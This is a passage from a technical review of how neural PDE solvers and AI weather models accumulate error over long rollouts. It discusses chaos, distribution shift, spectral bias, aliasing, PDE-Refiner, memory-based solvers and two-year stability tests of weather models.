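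A neural solver falls short of this in two ways. Suppose its errors grow at the correct rate of 0.1, but it adds a new error of 0.0001 in every time unit. Its total error can reach the tolerance after about 47 time units, even from an exact starting state. Suppose instead that it adds no new errors but magnifies existing ones at a rate of 0.2. An initial error of 0.0001 then reaches the tolerance after 35 time units instead of 69.

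Twin runs can distinguish these cases. Running a trusted solver from two nearly identical states shows how fast the physics separates them, and running the network from the same states shows how fast the network does. If the rates match, any extra error in the network's rollout comes from its one-step errors.

### Errors that shrink, persist or grow

Many systems are not chaotic. In a dissipative system such as the heat equation, the true dynamics shrink errors. A network that reproduces this damping also shrinks its own earlier errors, so if the error keeps growing, the growth must come from the model.

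Advection carries an error along without changing its size. The usual error is in phase, meaning that the shape is right but in the wrong place, and advection does not correct it. For example, if a network moves a sine wave 0.1% too slowly, the wave is half a wavelength behind after travelling 500 wavelengths. The relative error is then 2, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere, even though the shape is perfect. After 1,000 wavelengths, the wave is a full wavelength behind, so it matches the true wave again and the error is zero.

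Periodic flows combine both behaviours. Behind a cylinder in a slow stream, vortices break away in a regular rhythm, and nearby states settle into the same cycle. Errors that take the state off the cycle therefore shrink, while errors in timing persist. A group at the Technical University of Munich ran networks on such a flow for 200,000 steps. They tested three approaches, training each three times: a network trained on multi-step rollouts, a network trained with noise added to its inputs, and a diffusion model, which produces each new state by gradually removing noise. Every run stayed stable, even at flow speeds slightly above those in the training data. According to the group, simple, periodic trajectories prevent errors from accumulating. A stable rollout can still be out of phase with the true flow.

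The same group also tested a more complex flow close to the speed of sound. One of the three networks trained with noise drifted within a few thousand steps to a steady average flow with no vortices. Its values stayed bounded, so a test for blow-up alone would not have detected the failure. The diffusion models and the networks trained on rollouts stayed stable for all 200,000 steps, so a long rollout can be stable even when the flow is not periodic.

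In a chaotic system, the error curve eventually levels off because the difference between two unrelated states is bounded. After that, the size of the error gives almost no information about the model, since a perfect solver started from a slightly wrong initial state would score about the same as a mediocre solver that produces plausible states.

### Realistic states without the true trajectory

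Some users don't need the true trajectory. Someone who studies climate wants to know how often heatwaves occur, not the weather on a particular day decades ahead, and the same goes for a year-long weather rollout. For these uses, the attractor and the long-run statistics matter. The attractor is the set of states to which the system settles after its start-up phase, and the long-run statistics describe how often the system visits each part of that set. In many chaotic systems, these statistics are the same for almost every starting state, although individual trajectories differ completely.

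A low one-step error does not guarantee that a long rollout will visit the right states. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on the Lorenz 63 system, a three-variable model of convection. One network had an average error below 5% on 8,000 test points, yet its long rollouts visited the wrong states. It reproduced the positive Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9, the rate at which small errors grow, reasonably well, so checking error growth alone would have missed the fault. But it got the negative exponent, about −14.5, badly wrong. The negative exponent describes how quickly states return to the attractor after a small push away from it.

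They then added a second term to the loss, which penalised differences between the network's Jacobian and the true one. To compare long-run statistics, they used the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another:

| Network | Distance, ordinary loss | Distance, with Jacobian matching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 18.97 | 0.68 |
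| Residual network | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Fourier layers | 10.54 | 1.31 |

The improvement is large for all three, but the choice of network also matters a lot, since the residual network with the ordinary loss did about as well as the Fourier network with the better loss. The method also needs the true Jacobian, which a differentiable solver can supply but measured data cannot.

There is a theoretical reason to expect Jacobian matching to help. In an idealised class of chaotic systems, a model that closely matches both the true map and its Jacobian has a property called shadowing: for any true trajectory, the model has a trajectory from a slightly different starting state that stays close to it for all time. So a rollout can diverge from the true trajectory that shares its starting state and still stay near another true trajectory. Shadowing alone does not guarantee the right statistics, because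 that other trajectory may be an exceptional one, such as an unstable cycle, that almost no starting state leads to.

Other methods compare the distributions directly. *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors* (Jiang, 2023) reports that neural operators trained on squared error often forecast well over short periods but get the long-run statistics wrong. It presents two remedies. The first adds a loss based on optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, and requires an expert to choose which statistics to compare. The second uses contrastive learning, which trains another network to pick out the relevant features from the data, and did nearly as well without that expert choice. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) also uses optimal transport and states that its goal is to preserve the statistics rather than match trajectories.

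Training methods differ most clearly when the data are noisy. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) trains a network on how neighbouring states move relative to one another, and compares it with DySLIM, which trains on the long-run distribution. The test moved 5,000 points on the attractor forward in time with the true equations and with each network. As the noise in the training data increased, ordinary training produced an increasingly wrong distribution, while the other two methods limited this error. Those two were about equally good at short-term prediction, and DySLIM was slightly better on the long-run statistics.

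A model has to get the order and timing of states right, as well as their distribution. A program that picked a random training state at every step would match the distribution perfectly but contain no dynamics. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (Yang and Xue, 2026) therefore adds a loss on the change between frames at several time gaps. On two turbulent flows, the model was more accurate than neural operators in the short term and better reproduced the energy at each length scale and how quickly the flow mixes.

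A proof of stability has a similar limit. Massy, Shamekh and colleagues (2026), in *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems*, build a model that draws each new state at random from a learned distribution. The design guarantees that

$$\text{expected } V(\text{next state}) \;\le\; e^{-\gamma}\,V(\text{present state}) + c, \qquad V(x) = 1 + \|x\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number fixed in advance and $c$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 1$, a very large state shrinks on average to at most about 37% of its present $V$, plus the constant. From this they prove that the model settles into a single long-run distribution from any starting state. They do not prove that it is the true system's distribution, and a model that settled quickly into the wrong climate would satisfy the same inequality.

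They test accuracy separately on Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere with slow and fast variables. They compare the statistics, and they also apply a constant force to both the true system and the trained model and compare the responses. This is a harder test because the force moves the model away from its training states. The model predicted the changes in both mean and variance accurately and stayed stable where comparable models without the constraint did not.

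### Weather models that amplify errors too little

A neural solver can also magnify errors less than the real system does. In the atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones. They double within minutes or hours inside storm clouds, spread outwards, and change the weather of the whole planet after about two weeks. The predictability formula assumes a fixed $\lambda$, so each tenfold improvement in the starting state extends the forecast by the same amount. If every tenfold improvement also doubled the growth rate, successive improvements would add 23, 11.5 and 5.8 time units and so on, never more than 46 in total. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, using the term more strictly than in everyday speech.

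Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found no butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather. Tiny errors grew very slowly, and according to LMU Munich, the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. Their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared six AI models with ICON, a conventional weather model. They started five runs of each model from states that differed by 0.1% of the usual uncertainty, and measured how far the winds in the runs diverged.

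In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no such burst. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise and was not connected with rainfall, where the real growth starts. The fast growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM vanished when Selz and Craig ran the models on an ordinary processor, which rounds numbers less coarsely than a graphics processor.

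As the initial error was reduced, ICON's predictability time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. For Pangu-Weather and Aurora, it kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the reduction, as the formula with a fixed $\lambda$ predicts. After about two days, errors in all the models grew at a similar rate, doubling roughly every day. The AI models therefore reproduce the ordinary growth of large errors but not the faster growth of tiny ones.

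All these runs began on the same summer day in 2021, chosen for its strong storms over North America. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, used that day to test four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, the errors moved towards larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues also conclude that such models fail to reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors. At wavelengths near 400 km, only NeuralGCM-ENS supports that conclusion. Its initial spread was too small and did not catch up. The other three started with about as much spread as the conventional forecast, whose spread was already at its maximum at that scale, leaving no room for fast growth.

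### Why the growth is missing, and whether it matters

Selz and Craig blame the weather maps used for training, which contain errors about 1,000 times larger than the disturbances in their test. A model trained on such maps to minimise its average error does best by predicting the average of all outcomes that fit an uncertain input. It should therefore give almost the same forecast for two almost identical inputs.

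Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, agree that the data are responsible, but argue that this is because weather data leave out the small, fast processes that magnify tiny errors. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss on Lorenz 96, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given every variable at every solver step showed fast error growth much like the butterfly effect. Networks given only the slow variables, at every tenth step, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the correct value. Because the loss was the same throughout and the data contained no measurement errors, this experiment favours missing scales over Selz and Craig's explanation, at least for Lorenz 96.

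The networks given the incomplete data also forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, such a network learns the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them, which avoids the errors that tracking would add. A Lyapunov exponent that is too small can therefore be an advantage when only the slow variables are of interest.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew fast, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one on Lorenz 96 because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to cover a day, and the error added at each step could account for much of the lost accuracy.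 They do not claim that the 1-hour version's fast error growth is the true butterfly effect, because its training data still leave out many small processes and an hour is far longer than a conventional model's time step. They also see a warning sign in its runs, which spread further apart at the smallest scales than is physically possible.

Backward forecasts also suggest that these models have learned gentler dynamics. Running the heat equation backward in time turns damping into growth, and the shortest waves grow fastest. A conventional atmosphere model fails for the same reason when run in reverse. But a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained to predict earlier weather from later weather stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version.

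The missing growth seems to do little harm to daily forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that it begins to dominate only once the errors in the starting state fall to about a tenth of their present size. They add that it might matter sooner in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes.

The distinction between physical error growth and growth the model adds matters especially when researchers use an AI model to estimate how predictable the weather is. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) reports that GraphCast made skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks when run from starting states optimised for it. The same starting states cut Pangu-Weather's errors by up to 21%, so they must be closer to the real atmosphere in some respects. But the adjustments also compensate for GraphCast's biases, and a model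 that magnifies tiny errors too slowly would make long forecasts look easier than they are. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what GraphCast can do from well-chosen starting states than of how predictable the atmosphere is.

### When the network is more accurate than its training data

Köhler (also spelled Koehler) found that a network's rollout can come closer to the true solution than the solver that produced its training data. Koehler and Thuerey (2025) explain how this happens in *Neural Emulator Superiority*. They divide the network's error by the training solver's error, measuring both against a more accurate reference. A ratio below one means the network is more accurate than the solver.

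They prove that this is possible with a model of only two weights, which computes each new grid value from the old value at the same point and the old value to its left. In an advection problem where the profile moves exactly one grid point per step, the correct weights are 0 and 1. The training data contain only waves 20 grid points long and come from a stable but crude solver that wrongly flattens them, keeping 91% of their height per step. The best-fitting weights, about 0.08 and 0.84, reproduce this error exactly.

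On waves 10 grid points long, the solver keeps 75% of the height at each step and the trained model keeps 90%. After ten steps, 6% of the height remains in the solver and 36% in the model. The model does better because the solver flattens short waves much more than long ones, and two weights are too few to copy that pattern. The model does worse on a uniform background, which it shrinks by 8% at every step while the solver preserves it perfectly.

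Larger networks can show the same effect during a rollout. Koehler and Thuerey trained several architectures on advection and tested them on the kinds of starting state used in training. None could beat the training solver on the first step, because they had learned to imitate it, but nearly all beat it after some further steps. When the test included waves that were absent from the training data, only a plain convolutional network, which combines neighbouring grid values, kept an advantage like the two-weight model's.

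Koehler and Thuerey also tried Burgers' equation, with a training solver that stops its calculation too early and so moves sharp fronts at the wrong speed. A network trained only on the first two frames, before any sharp fronts had formed, later moved the fronts more accurately than that solver did. They suspect that the network learned the smooth motion well and extended it to the fronts, but they have not proved this. The advantage lasted for a limited number of steps.

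The effect seems to be larger when the training solver is less accurate, because a more accurate solver leaves less room for improvement. But in the advection rollouts, nearly all the networks overtook even a fairly accurate training solver. Koehler and Thuerey also cite a 2024 study by Mohan and colleagues in which networks learned the errors in their simulation data instead of correcting them.

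## When the model's own output is an unfamiliar input

During a rollout, a neural solver takes its own predictions as input, and these can differ from any true state, for example by lacking fine detail or having faint ripples between neighbouring grid points. A common explanation for failed rollouts is that the network makes larger errors on such unfamiliar inputs, and these errors make the next input even less familiar.

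### Two distributions of states

Let $p_k$ be the distribution of true states after $k$ steps, for the initial conditions from which the training trajectories start. One-step training makes the network accurate on average over states drawn from $p_k$. As Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022) explain in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, a rollout replaces this distribution with another. Applying the network to every state in $p_k$ gives a new distribution, the pushforward $f_\#\,p_k$. The true states one step later have the distribution $p_{k+1}$. Training never removes all the error, so

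$$f_\#\,p_k \neq p_{k+1}.$$

The network learned from states in its training data, but during rollout its next input is its own prediction, a mismatch called distribution shift. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026), a paper on simulating an oil field, warns that the error on predicted states can therefore be far larger than the training loss suggests.

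*DiffusionRollout* notes that the term "exposure bias" comes from earlier work on generating sequences, such as sentences. In text generation, a network trained on human text has to continue text it generated itself. Unlike a predicted word, which is always a real word, a predicted flow can contain patterns that no real flow has.

"Out-of-distribution" has another meaning in this literature. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) uses it for an unfamiliar kind of initial condition, such as an arrangement of lines that the random generator behind the training data would not produce. The user supplies that unfamiliar state before the first step, whereas in a rollout from a familiar start the network produces the unfamiliar states itself.

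### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A predicted state can be wrong and still resemble the training data. For example, a wave with a phase error is still a well-formed wave, and the network is as accurate on it as on any other, but the rollout error grows anyway. Similarly, when a chaotic rollout has left the true trajectory but stayed on the attractor, its states still resemble the training data and the network remains accurate on them.

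A rollout can also recover from an unfamiliar state. Even if no training state contains a faint zigzag, the heat equation would erase one almost at once, and so would a network that had learned this damping.

A second way of splitting the rollout error separates the two effects. Adding and subtracting $\Phi_{\Delta t}(\hat u_n)$, the true next state after the predicted one, gives

$$e_{n+1} = \underbrace{\Phi_{\Delta t}(\hat u_n) - \Phi_{\Delta t}(u_n)}_{\text{old error, moved by the physics}} + \underbrace{f_\theta(\hat u_n) - \Phi_{\Delta t}(\hat u_n)}_{\text{one-step error at the predicted state}}.$$

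Distribution shift can only affect the one-step error at the predicted state. While $e_n$ is small, that error is approximately

$$d_n + (J_n - K_n)\,e_n,$$

where $d_n$ is the one-step error at the true state, $J_n$ the update Jacobian and $K_n$ the Jacobian of the true flow map. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, split the network's Jacobian in the same way. For small errors, then, "the network is less accurate on its own states" and "the network stretches errors differently from the physics" describe the same effect. They come apart when errors are large, because a Jacobian describes only the close neighbourhood of a true state.

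### The feedback argument

*Stable by Construction* (2026) gives a typical short version of the argument: local errors can carry a rollout away from the training states and then propagate through later predictions. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Predicted states differ systematically from true states.
2. The training data do not determine how the network responds to such states.
3. The network's one-step error is therefore larger on them.
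4. The next prediction is therefore even less like a true state, and the cycle repeats.

There is good evidence that predicted states differ systematically from real ones. Cai and Lin adapted Microsoft's weather model Aurora to the region around Taiwan and trained a small classifier to tell its one-step forecasts from real weather data. The forecasts looked realistic even to experts, but the classifier was right almost 100% of the time. The classifier used Aurora's internal representation of each state, so Aurora processes the two kinds of input differently. A detectable difference can still be harmless. For example, if a model rounded every temperature to two decimals, its output would be easy to detect, but the rounding would do little damage.

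Floryan's result for linear systems supports the claim that the data leave the network's response undetermined, but only for directions in which the data have no energy. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) shows that a linear model learns the response more slowly in directions where the data have less energy. If wave $k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$ in the training inputs, the error in the model's response to that wave shrinks like $e^{-\sigma_k^2 t}$ over training time $t$. In the paper's smooth data set, the variance falls as $k^{-4}$, so the tenth wave takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first, and training usually stops long before then.

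But a network's design also affects how it responds to inputs that the training data don't cover. Bangera and Gupta trained several small networks on the same Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data. For each one, they calculated what the rollout error would be if the network made the same one-step errors as it does at true states and the true physics carried those errors forward. They then divided the actual rollout error by this figure. A ratio well above one means the network's response to its own errors increased the rollout error. Typical ratios were 0.93 for an FNO and 1.0 for a U-Net (a convolutional network that processes a field at several resolutions), but 12 for a residual network and 33 for a transformer.

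The same ratio can be used to test whether one-step errors on predicted states add to the total. Bangera and Gupta measured it for 74 trained networks on four chaotic equations after one Lyapunov time, the time in which the physics magnifies a small error about 2.7 times. The ratio was at most 1.25 in 34 networks, so nearly half showed hardly any feedback by then, although they had trained only on true states. It was at least 4 in 20 others. In one group of FNOs the typical ratio was 0.48, so the extra errors on predicted states partly cancelled the old ones. All the networks were small and the equations one-dimensional, and feedback could still set in later, when errors are larger.

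Cai and Lin's evidence on this point is less direct. They compared a rollout with forecasts that reach each lead time in a single call, and the rollout's error grew faster. But a rollout would add an error at each step, and the atmosphere would magnify it, even if every input resembled the training data. They also fine-tuned the model on its own one-step outputs, which cut the seven-day error in near-surface temperature by 14%. That supports the argument, but the training target was the true next state, so the model also learned to correct errors it would otherwise have passed on. Random noise on the inputs, which does not imitate the model's own errors, cut the error by 11%.

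Whether the cycle repeats depends on how strongly each step pulls the state back toward the training data. Suppose each step halves the state's existing distance from the training data, by some measure, and then adds 0.01. The distance settles at 0.02. The neural solvers that ran for 200,000 steps on simple flows must have settled in a similar way, and some neural weather models recover from noisy inputs.

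In Cai and Lin's forecasts, the distance kept growing for at least a week, from 0.007 after six hours to 1.105 after seven days. They measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of two groups of states in a network's internal representation. Because FID compares groups rather than individual forecasts, a model that predicted realistic weather on the wrong days could still score well. The rise is therefore a sign that the forecasts became unrealistic as well as inaccurate. The table that lists FID beside forecast error does not show how closely the two are related, because it seems to mix results from two models. Its seven-day errors match those given elsewhere for the fine-tuned version, but its seven-day FID matches the original's.

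### Why a tiny error can make a state unfamiliar

An error can be negligible by the usual measures and still give a state a feature that the training data lack. Take a field $\sin x$ and add an error of $0.001 \sin 60x$. The relative $L_2$ error is 0.1%. But differentiating a wave multiplies it by its wavenumber, and PDEs are made of derivatives:

| Quantity | Size of the error relative to the true value |
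|---|---|
| Field | 0.001 |
| First derivative | 0.06 |
| Second derivative | 3.6 |
| Fourth derivative | about 13,000 |

A convolutional layer that subtracts neighbouring values does something similar to taking these derivatives, although a neural solver does not compute them explicitly. If no training state had a sixtieth wave stronger than 0.00001, the sixtieth wave in this input is also a hundred times outside the training range.

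Missing structure can matter as much as spurious structure. If a network removes all the faint, short-wavelength waves from its output, the error is small, but its next input is smoother than any state in the training data.

In a linear equation with constant coefficients, such as the heat equation, each wave evolves on its own, and fine-scale errors stay at fine scales. Nonlinear terms mix the scales. The term $u\,\partial u/\partial x$ multiplies waves together, and the product of waves 25 and 30 contains waves 5 and 55:

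$$\sin 25x \,\sin 30x = \tfrac12\,(\cos 5x - \cos 55x).$$

If the true state contains wave 25 with amplitude 1, an error of 0.001 in wave 30 changes wave 5 at a rate of 0.0025 per unit time. That is too slow to notice in one short step, but it puts error into a long wave, where the physics of a chaotic system can magnify it.

### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is a network's poor fit of fine-scale structure. The usual explanation is that networks learn long waves before short ones, but Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay show that this is true of only some networks.

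In one experiment, five models were trained to solve a simple static problem, $-u'' = f$, whose solution contains each wave of the input divided by roughly the square of its wavenumber. A linear FNO given smooth inputs learned each wave at its own speed, and the short waves most slowly. In plain fully connected networks, the error was about the same size at every wavenumber beyond the first few, and training lowered it everywhere at once. The true solution gets weaker as the wavenumber rises, so an error that stays the same size eventually exceeds it. Beyond that point the prediction is mostly error, even though the network learned all the waves at the same speed.

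With smooth inputs, the strength of wave $k$ in the true solution falls roughly as $k^{-4}$. If the error is a ten-thousandth of the strength of the first wave, it overtakes the solution at wave 10. Making the network a hundred times more accurate only moves that point to about wave 32. One-step accuracy can therefore improve a great deal while much of the fine structure remains wrong.

How much error remains depends partly on the data. When every input wave had the same variance, a linear version of the fully connected network learned the problem to machine precision, while the nonlinear version levelled off at a higher error. In this network, the remaining error lay in patterns that training corrects very slowly, only because all the training examples share one set of weights. When Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay omitted the interactions between examples from their calculation, the slow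 patterns disappeared. The problem has no time steps, so the experiment explains where one-step errors come from but not how they grow.

### Aliasing

Neural solvers can also create false structure. A grid of 16 points can represent waves with up to 8 cycles. Squaring a wave with 6 cycles produces one with 12, which takes the same values on those 16 points as a wave with 4 cycles, so its energy appears at the wrong scale. This effect, called aliasing, is a well-known cause of blow-up in classical solvers that convert between waves and grid values.

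In *Towards Stability of Autoregressive Neural Operators*, McCabe, Harrington and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an FNO switches in the same way. It filters waves, returns to grid values and applies a nonlinear function at each point, which creates new short waves. A standard FNO cannot easily filter these out, because part of the signal bypasses the filter in every layer.

A test on a turbulent flow used a time step 300 times shorter than usual to make each prediction easy. An FNO that kept all wavenumbers was slightly more accurate at first than versions that discarded the shortest waves, but it soon diverged. The error appeared first in the shortest waves, close to the grid's resolution limit, which is consistent with aliasing. The weather model FourCastNet, which has a related design, developed spikes at particular wavenumbers that are also consistent with aliasing.

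McCabe and colleagues connect aliasing with distribution shift. They argue that as errors build up, the inputs drift to states where the trained network's behavior is unknown. Once the states were corrupted enough, the error grew exponentially. Some layers had weights that could amplify a signal up to 50 times, which may explain part of that growth. The spectra are consistent with aliasing but do not prove that it started the divergence, since a network that amplified short waves for any other reason could produce similar spectra.

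### PDE-Refiner

*PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) was an influential attempt to make neural solvers accurate at every scale. It began with a U-Net trained on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with 256 grid points and time steps of about 0.8. The network's rollouts stayed close to the true solution for about 75 time units, or 94 steps. Most of the activity in this equation is in waves 1 to 25, and the network's one-step predictions were accurate only there. Lippe and colleagues concluded that a network trained on squared error learns faint waves poorly, because they contribute almost nothing to the loss, and that the nonlinear term later spreads the resulting errors to the strong waves.

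Their solution is to call the network several times per time step. The first call predicts the next state as usual. Before each further call, the method adds random noise to the current prediction. The network, which also sees the previous state, estimates this noise so that the method can subtract it. The noise drowns out any part of the prediction that is much fainter than the noise itself, so the network has to reconstruct those parts from the previous state. The noise becomes weaker with each of the $K$ refinements:

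$$\sigma_k = \sigma_{\min}^{\,k/K}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

With three refinements and the $\sigma_{\min}$ that Lippe and colleagues chose for this equation, the noise levels are about 0.08, 0.006 and 0.0004, so each refinement works on fainter structure than the last. The noise is equally strong at every wavenumber, which stops the strong waves from dominating the task. During training, the method adds the noise to true states rather than to predictions, so the network learns to restore what the noise hides and to ignore larger errors that earlier calls may have left.

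The method resembles a diffusion model, but it uses far fewer calls and much weaker final noise. A standard diffusion model with a common noise schedule did no better than the plain U-Net. These are some of the other results:

| Method | Time close to the truth |
|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 75.4 |
| Four times as many weights | 79.7 |
| Average of five networks | 79.7 |
| Loss with extra weight on short waves | 66.9 |
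| Second network trained to predict the first one's error | 75.7 |
| PDE-Refiner, one refinement | 89.8 |
| PDE-Refiner, three refinements | 97.5 |
| PDE-Refiner, eight refinements | 98.3 |

Several results support the diagnosis. PDE-Refiner's one-step error on the strongest wave, number 7, was almost the same as the plain network's, so its longer rollouts must have come from better predictions of the fainter waves, including waves 1 to 6, which are long but weak. When Lippe and colleagues reduced the grid to 32 points, which removed most of the short waves from the data, PDE-Refiner's advantage disappeared. It grew again as they restored the resolution, while the plain network did about equally well at every resolution.

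In Lippe and colleagues' comparison, pushforward training, which trains a network to continue from its own predictions, did not lengthen the rollouts at all. It should have helped if unfamiliar inputs had been the main problem. Removing all waves with wavenumbers above 60 from the plain network's predictions did not help either, so excess energy in the shortest waves was not the main problem in this case, whatever its role in McCabe and colleagues' FNO.

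Some of the gain may come from reduced overfitting, because the added noise gives the network slightly different examples each time and makes the training data harder to memorise. With a tenth of the training trajectories, PDE-Refiner did about as well as the plain U-Net with all of them (75.3 and 75.4 time units). Lippe and colleagues treat the reduced overfitting as a side benefit, but their experiments do not separate its effect from that of the better treatment of faint waves.

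On Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional turbulent flow with a steady force, the gain was smaller. PDE-Refiner's predictions stayed well correlated with the truth for 10.66 time units, compared with 9.66 for the plain U-Net and 6.45 for an FNO. Lippe and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the coarse 64 by 64 grid, which has fewer short waves and makes them less faint. With three refinements, the method needs four network calls per step, so it took 16.5 seconds to produce the test rollouts, compared with 4.0 for the plain U-Net. The solver that generated the data took 31 minutes. The method also helps FNOs less than U-Nets, because FNO layers cut off the short waves that contain much of the noise.

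Random noise also makes it possible to run the same forecast many times. Lippe and colleagues ran 32 rollouts from each starting state, and the time at which the rollouts began to disagree was a good predictor of how long the forecast would remain accurate ($R^2 = 0.86$).

Later solvers also produce each state from noise. *DiffusionRollout* uses a diffusion model and adjusts the length of its time steps during the rollout. Others use flow matching, a related method that learns to move a random field smoothly towards a realistic one.

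### Does fine-scale error grow, or does each step add more?

Lippe and colleagues and McCabe and colleagues both describe fine-scale errors that grow or spread until they ruin the rollout. Ainslie and colleagues studied 29 Kuramoto–Sivashinsky models and concluded instead that the fine-scale error after ten steps was only what the individual steps had added, with no special amplification of short waves.

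The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Ten steps in that study cover only 0.01 time units, which is too short for the nonlinear term to move much error between scales. The study also tested only models that add a small predicted change to the current state. These models pass every wave on almost unchanged, so they could hardly have amplified short waves strongly. McCabe and colleagues saw rapid growth in a different kind of network and over a longer rollout.

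Error can also accumulate without being amplified. The true equation would remove much of the short-wave error that these models carry from one step to the next. If each step adds nearly the same error, a model that carries it forward unchanged will have about 1,000 times the error of one step after 1,000 steps. If the error were instead removed completely at every step, only the latest step's error would remain.

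Whether errors spread from short waves to long ones is a separate question, and the ten-step test provides little evidence about it. In November 2026, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay again wrote that errors in small scales are amplified over time in models of turbulence, although Ainslie and Chattopadhyay had also worked on the study that found no special amplification. One way to settle the question would be to add a known error to a single short wave, run both the network and a trusted solver, and compare how much of the error reaches each of the other waves.

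### When the state no longer holds enough information

Blurring causes another problem because two flows can look the same at large scales but develop differently if their fine structure differs. Once a network has lost the fine structure, its current state no longer determines what should happen next, though earlier states may still help predict it.

A two-variable example shows why. Let $y$ stand for the large scales and $z$ for the fine ones:

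$$y_{n+1} = a\,y_n + b\,z_n, \qquad z_{n+1} = c\,y_n + d\,z_n.$$

Eliminating $z$ gives an exact equation for the large scales alone:

$$y_{n+1} = a\,y_n + bc\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} d^{\,n-1-j}\,y_j + b\,d^{\,n} z_0.$$

The next large-scale state depends on the present and all earlier large-scale states, and on the unknown fine structure at the start. If $d = 0.5$, the influence of an earlier state halves with every step further back. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a method from statistical physics, extends this result to nonlinear systems.

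In *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts*, Armegioiu (2026) argues that a solver needs a memory. If two different histories lead to the same visible state but to different futures, a solver that sees only that state must be wrong about at least one of the futures by at least half the distance between them. His model keeps a short list of numbers that summarises the rollout so far, updates it at every step and feeds it into the middle of the network.

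One study tested a neural solver with and without memory on gas flows with shock waves. With true inputs, the two versions had nearly the same one-step errors, 0.079 with memory and 0.078 without for the shortest step. After 20 steps on their own output, memory reduced the error by 43%, from 1.25 to 0.71. Since memory had little effect on single steps from true states, it must have helped the network handle its own predictions or their accumulated errors.

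That was the best result. In other tests on the same kind of flow, the reduction ranged from under 1% to 37%, and on a second kind of flow it was at most 5%. Armegioiu concludes that memory helps more in longer rollouts, but the tests make this hard to judge. With the same step length, the memory model's error was 1.69 after 10 steps and 0.71 after 20, so the two tests cannot be directly comparable. Many of the errors are also above 1, which is the error from predicting zero everywhere.

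In the 20-step rollouts, memory reduced the error in the longest waves by 29 to 61%, depending on the variable. In the shortest waves, which carry the fine structure, the change ranged from a 7% decrease in error to a 12% increase, and the errors remained 8 to 31 times the size of the true signal. The memory seems to make up for the effect of the missing fine structure on the large scales without restoring the fine structure itself.

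Giving a network more past states does not always help. When Lippe and colleagues gave their U-Net two past states instead of one, its one-step predictions improved, but its accurate rollout time fell from 75.4 to 61.7. They explain that the network comes to rely on the difference between the two states, which is very similar to the change it has to predict, and that in a rollout this difference contains the network's own errors. Their 256-point grid also captured nearly all the structure in the true states, so an earlier state had little missing information to supply.

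## How long rollouts fail, and what one-step accuracy says about it

A long rollout can fail in several ways, and a test that detects one kind of failure can miss another. A blow-up, which often starts at a few grid points, is the easiest to detect because temperatures or wind speeds soon exceed physically possible values.

Drift is a slower failure, in which an average moves steadily away from its true value while each state still looks reasonable. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) describes a clear case in a simulation of a collapsing star. A network replaced the part of a classical solver that handles the exchange of energy between neutrinos and matter, and its output affected its input at the next time step. One run completed 6,000 steps without crashing, but its density ended 19.9% too low. The error grew linearly, which suggests that each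 step added a small error in the same direction.

Weather models can also lose the seasonal cycle, for example by staying in winter all year. A rollout can gain too much fine-scale energy, which shows up as speckle or ripples, or it can lose fine detail and become blurred (smoothing). Leaving the true trajectory is not a failure in a chaotic system, since even a perfect solver eventually does so.

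### Eight weather models run for two years

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) measured three of these failures in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*. They ran eight published models for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps, and compared the results with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations.

A rollout counts as blowing up if the highest or lowest value anywhere on the globe grows exponentially for 30 days and also goes well outside the range seen in ERA5 since 1979. The window is only six days for FourCastNet because it failed so quickly.

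For the seasonal cycle, they compute a variance ratio,

$$\frac{\overline{(\hat u - c)^2}}{\overline{(u - c)^2}},$$

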